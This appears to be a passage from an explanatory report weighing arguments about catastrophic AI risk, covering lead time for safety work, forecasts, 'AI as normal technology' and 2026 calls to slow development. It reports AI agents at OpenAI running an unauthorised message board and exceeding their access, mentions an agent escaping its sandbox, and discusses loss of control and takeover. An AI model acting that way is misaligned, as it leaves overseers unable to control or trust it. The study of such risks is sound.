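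The remedy also takes time. Chan and colleagues point out that passing laws, setting up institutions and building physical protections can take years, so governments that began only once the dangerous capabilities existed would finish too late. The European Union, for example, proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024, with many of its requirements taking effect later. Technical work can take longer. Researchers published the off-switch game in 2016, and ten years later nobody knows how to give a language model the kind of goal it requires.

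Finally, the date when general AI will arrive is uncertain. If everyone knew it would arrive in 2070, they could work out when to start working on its risks. Without a date, anyone who waits may start too late.

Suppose safety work takes ten years, and general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in the first decade, 40% in the second and 50% later. If people start the work now, they have a 90% chance of finishing before general AI arrives. If they wait ten years, that chance falls to 50%. Starting now therefore raises the chance of finishing in time by 40 percentage points, even though general AI probably won't arrive for more than ten years.

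The extra coverage is always equal to the chance of arrival in the second decade, so it changes with the forecast.

| Chance of arrival: first decade, second decade, later | Uncovered if work starts now | Uncovered if work starts in ten years | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| 2%, 8%, 90% | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 60% | 85% | 25 points |

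The last row is closer to the AI Futures Project's view. In that case, a ten-year programme is still better than nothing but usually finishes too late, so quicker measures and delaying the arrival matter more. If a slowdown moved half of that 60% into the second decade, a programme started now would finish too late in 30% of cases instead of 60%.

Early work may also be useless, because people have to guess what future systems will be like. Suppose there is only a one-in-four chance that today's work will apply to them, and that otherwise researchers have to start again after ten years. The gain in the first row then falls from 40 points to 10. If the chance is one in twenty, the gain falls to 2 points.

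Covering a case reduces the chance of catastrophe but may not eliminate it. If an unprepared arrival led to catastrophe one time in ten, and finished safety work halved that risk, a gain in coverage of 40 percentage points would reduce the total risk by 2 points. If the work had a one-in-four chance of applying, the reduction would be half a point. That could still justify a large research budget, given the stakes, but it would be a weaker argument for stopping AI development altogether.

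Waiting has advantages that the example leaves out, since later researchers will know more about the systems and have better tools. If clear warning signs were certain to appear ten years in advance, waiting for them would do no harm. Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George expected something like this when they dismissed the idea of a takeover in 2015 and 2016. But OpenAI's agents ran an unauthorised message board for weeks before the company understood the warnings, and METR found models inside Anthropic that were ahead of anything the public could use. It makes sense to start early on work that takes a long time or applies to many kinds of system, and to leave the details of particular systems until later.

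### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded the Google Brain laboratory, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might matter one day, but nobody had yet landed on the planet, and he saw no productive way to work on the problem.

Comparing AI risk to overpopulation on Mars assumes that the problem is centuries away and that people will notice it coming, as settlers would if their colony gradually filled up. Stuart Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. Companies are spending enormous sums to build general AI, so asking what happens if they succeed is part of the project.

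Ng's point about productive work was stronger. In 2015 researchers had few systems on which to study deception or resistance to shutdown, and much of their work was theory that had a low chance of being useful and may never apply to a language model. By 2026 they could measure misconduct in real models, test remedies and see which ones failed, so they no longer lacked productive work to do.

### Tiny probabilities and vast harms

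Another worry is that multiplying a tiny probability by a vast harm can justify anything. In an extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a trillion lives with magic powers. If you think there is one chance in a billion that he is telling the truth, giving him the wallet saves a thousand lives on average, and he can always promise more. Reasoning that leads you to hand it over is flawed, and an argument for AI safety that relied on one chance in a billion and all the people who might ever live would have the same flaw.

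The published estimates are not that small, however. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. Carlsmith first estimated about 5%, then over 10%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%. That was the experts' figure, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Even this lowest estimate is about one in 260, and people buy insurance against fires that are less likely than that. The case for prevention holds even if we count only the people alive today.

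Estimates of the risk are still uncertain. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Alarming figures also don't all describe the same outcome. IDM also reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe.

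The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. That is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 3% and 10%, but it doesn't justify acting as if the probability were zero, which is also an estimate and has less support. Cheap measures that would help across a wide range of estimates are easier to defend than expensive ones that make sense only if the highest estimates are right.

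### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society, but over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories around them. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, safety rules slow adoption further.

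Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can stay in control. In their view, the power a system has over its surroundings is what matters, and people decide how much to give it. A company would be unlikely to put an AI system in charge of something important before it had proved reliable at less important jobs. Ordinary engineering offers many other protections, such as giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring it, and cutting it off automatically when it misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that make society more resilient rather than policies that restrict who can build advanced AI, because they think such restrictions would concentrate power and create new weaknesses.

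The evidence on robots and daily life mostly supports them. AI systems that do well on tests have often failed to do useful work, and Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation might slow even generally superhuman systems. The July incidents also partly support them, because OpenAI had left its agents with unnecessary access and had ignored alarms, and the repairs were standard security measures.

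The same incidents show a gap in the argument about slow adoption. The agents caused harm from inside the laboratory that was testing them, without hospitals or factories having to adopt them. Automated AI research would also take place within the few companies best able to adopt it quickly. They can start using a new method the same day, without waiting for customers to reorganise.

The argument about control depends on companies applying the protections, which OpenAI failed to do in July, and on those protections still working against more capable systems, which nobody can test in advance. But supporters of early work and Narayanan and Kapoor would agree on much of what to do, since monitoring, limited access and better defences would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Those measures take years to spread, so the argument from lead time applies to them too.

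### Whether the long run distracts from the present

Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. Companies might even welcome the distraction, because rules for imaginary future machines cost them less than rules for current products.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased worry about catastrophe but did not significantly reduce worry about immediate harms, which remained the bigger concern.

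The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. They are weaker evidence about governments and charities, which have limited time and money, because participants did not have to choose between concerns. A few headlines may also have less effect than years of news coverage.

The AI Impacts survey suggests that researchers can hold both concerns too. In it, 83% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The survey also found that 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Portfolio also describes a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, because researchers can take a risk seriously without naming it as their main concern.

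Some measures address both present harms and long-run risks. A duty to report incidents would expose a biased hiring program as well as an agent that escapes its sandbox. Other measures compete for money, and a government that paid only for research on superintelligence would be neglecting people whom AI is harming now. That is an argument about how much to spend on each, and it doesn't make long-run work worthless.

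### Calls to slow down

In 2026, people who build advanced AI began asking for limits on its pace. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and he proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies, and international cooperation. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that Amodei has since written a second part, which lists five things he thinks AI legislation should include.

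Chan and colleagues, whose paper also came out in September, have 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They ask governments to do three things:

- Find out how far AI companies have automated their research, through compulsory reporting and outside auditors.
- Develop ways to limit the pace, such as safety conditions for further development, the means to pause particular work in data centres, and methods for checking that companies and countries keep to an agreement.
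- Prepare for the effects, with emergency plans and protections against anyone using AI to seize power.

They don't ask for an immediate halt, and they warn that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. Lifland and colleagues go further and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

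Their agreement deserves some weight because they know the systems well, and a real slowdown would cost the companies money. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, one of the 22 authors, expected in 2015 that people would keep control of AI by being proactive. He now treats loss of control as a risk that warrants urgent work.

The companies' interests are a reason to treat their warnings with caution. Warning that a product may soon be too powerful also advertises it, and strict rules can be easier for large companies to meet than for new rivals. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. A company may be sincere when it asks everyone to slow down while speeding up itself, since it could fall behind if it stopped alone. But the request involves little sacrifice until the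 company acts on it. OpenAI's training pauses did involve some sacrifice, although they followed failures of its own.

The 22 signatories' views are also not independent, because they read the same studies, many know one another, and people who expect AI to be transformative are more likely to work on it. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company staff could be less sceptical because of what they can see at work or because working there has shaped their beliefs.

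Researchers as a whole are divided over how fast AI should progress. In late 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents felt most hopeful about faster progress over the next five years, 34% about slower progress, and 29% about the current pace. Support for slowing down was higher in more recent surveys. Nearly four in ten of the researchers in the October Cybernews survey wanted to slow the most advanced systems, and Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Because the questions and respondents differed, these surveys can't show how far opinion has moved.

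OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump rejected it, according to The Indian Express. Huang has an interest too, since his company sells the chips. Support from Hinton and Bengio counts for more than the corporate statements on either side, because neither man has a product to sell. But they are better placed to judge that nobody knows how to control such systems than to predict when the systems will arrive, so the calls support preparing much more than they support any particular date.
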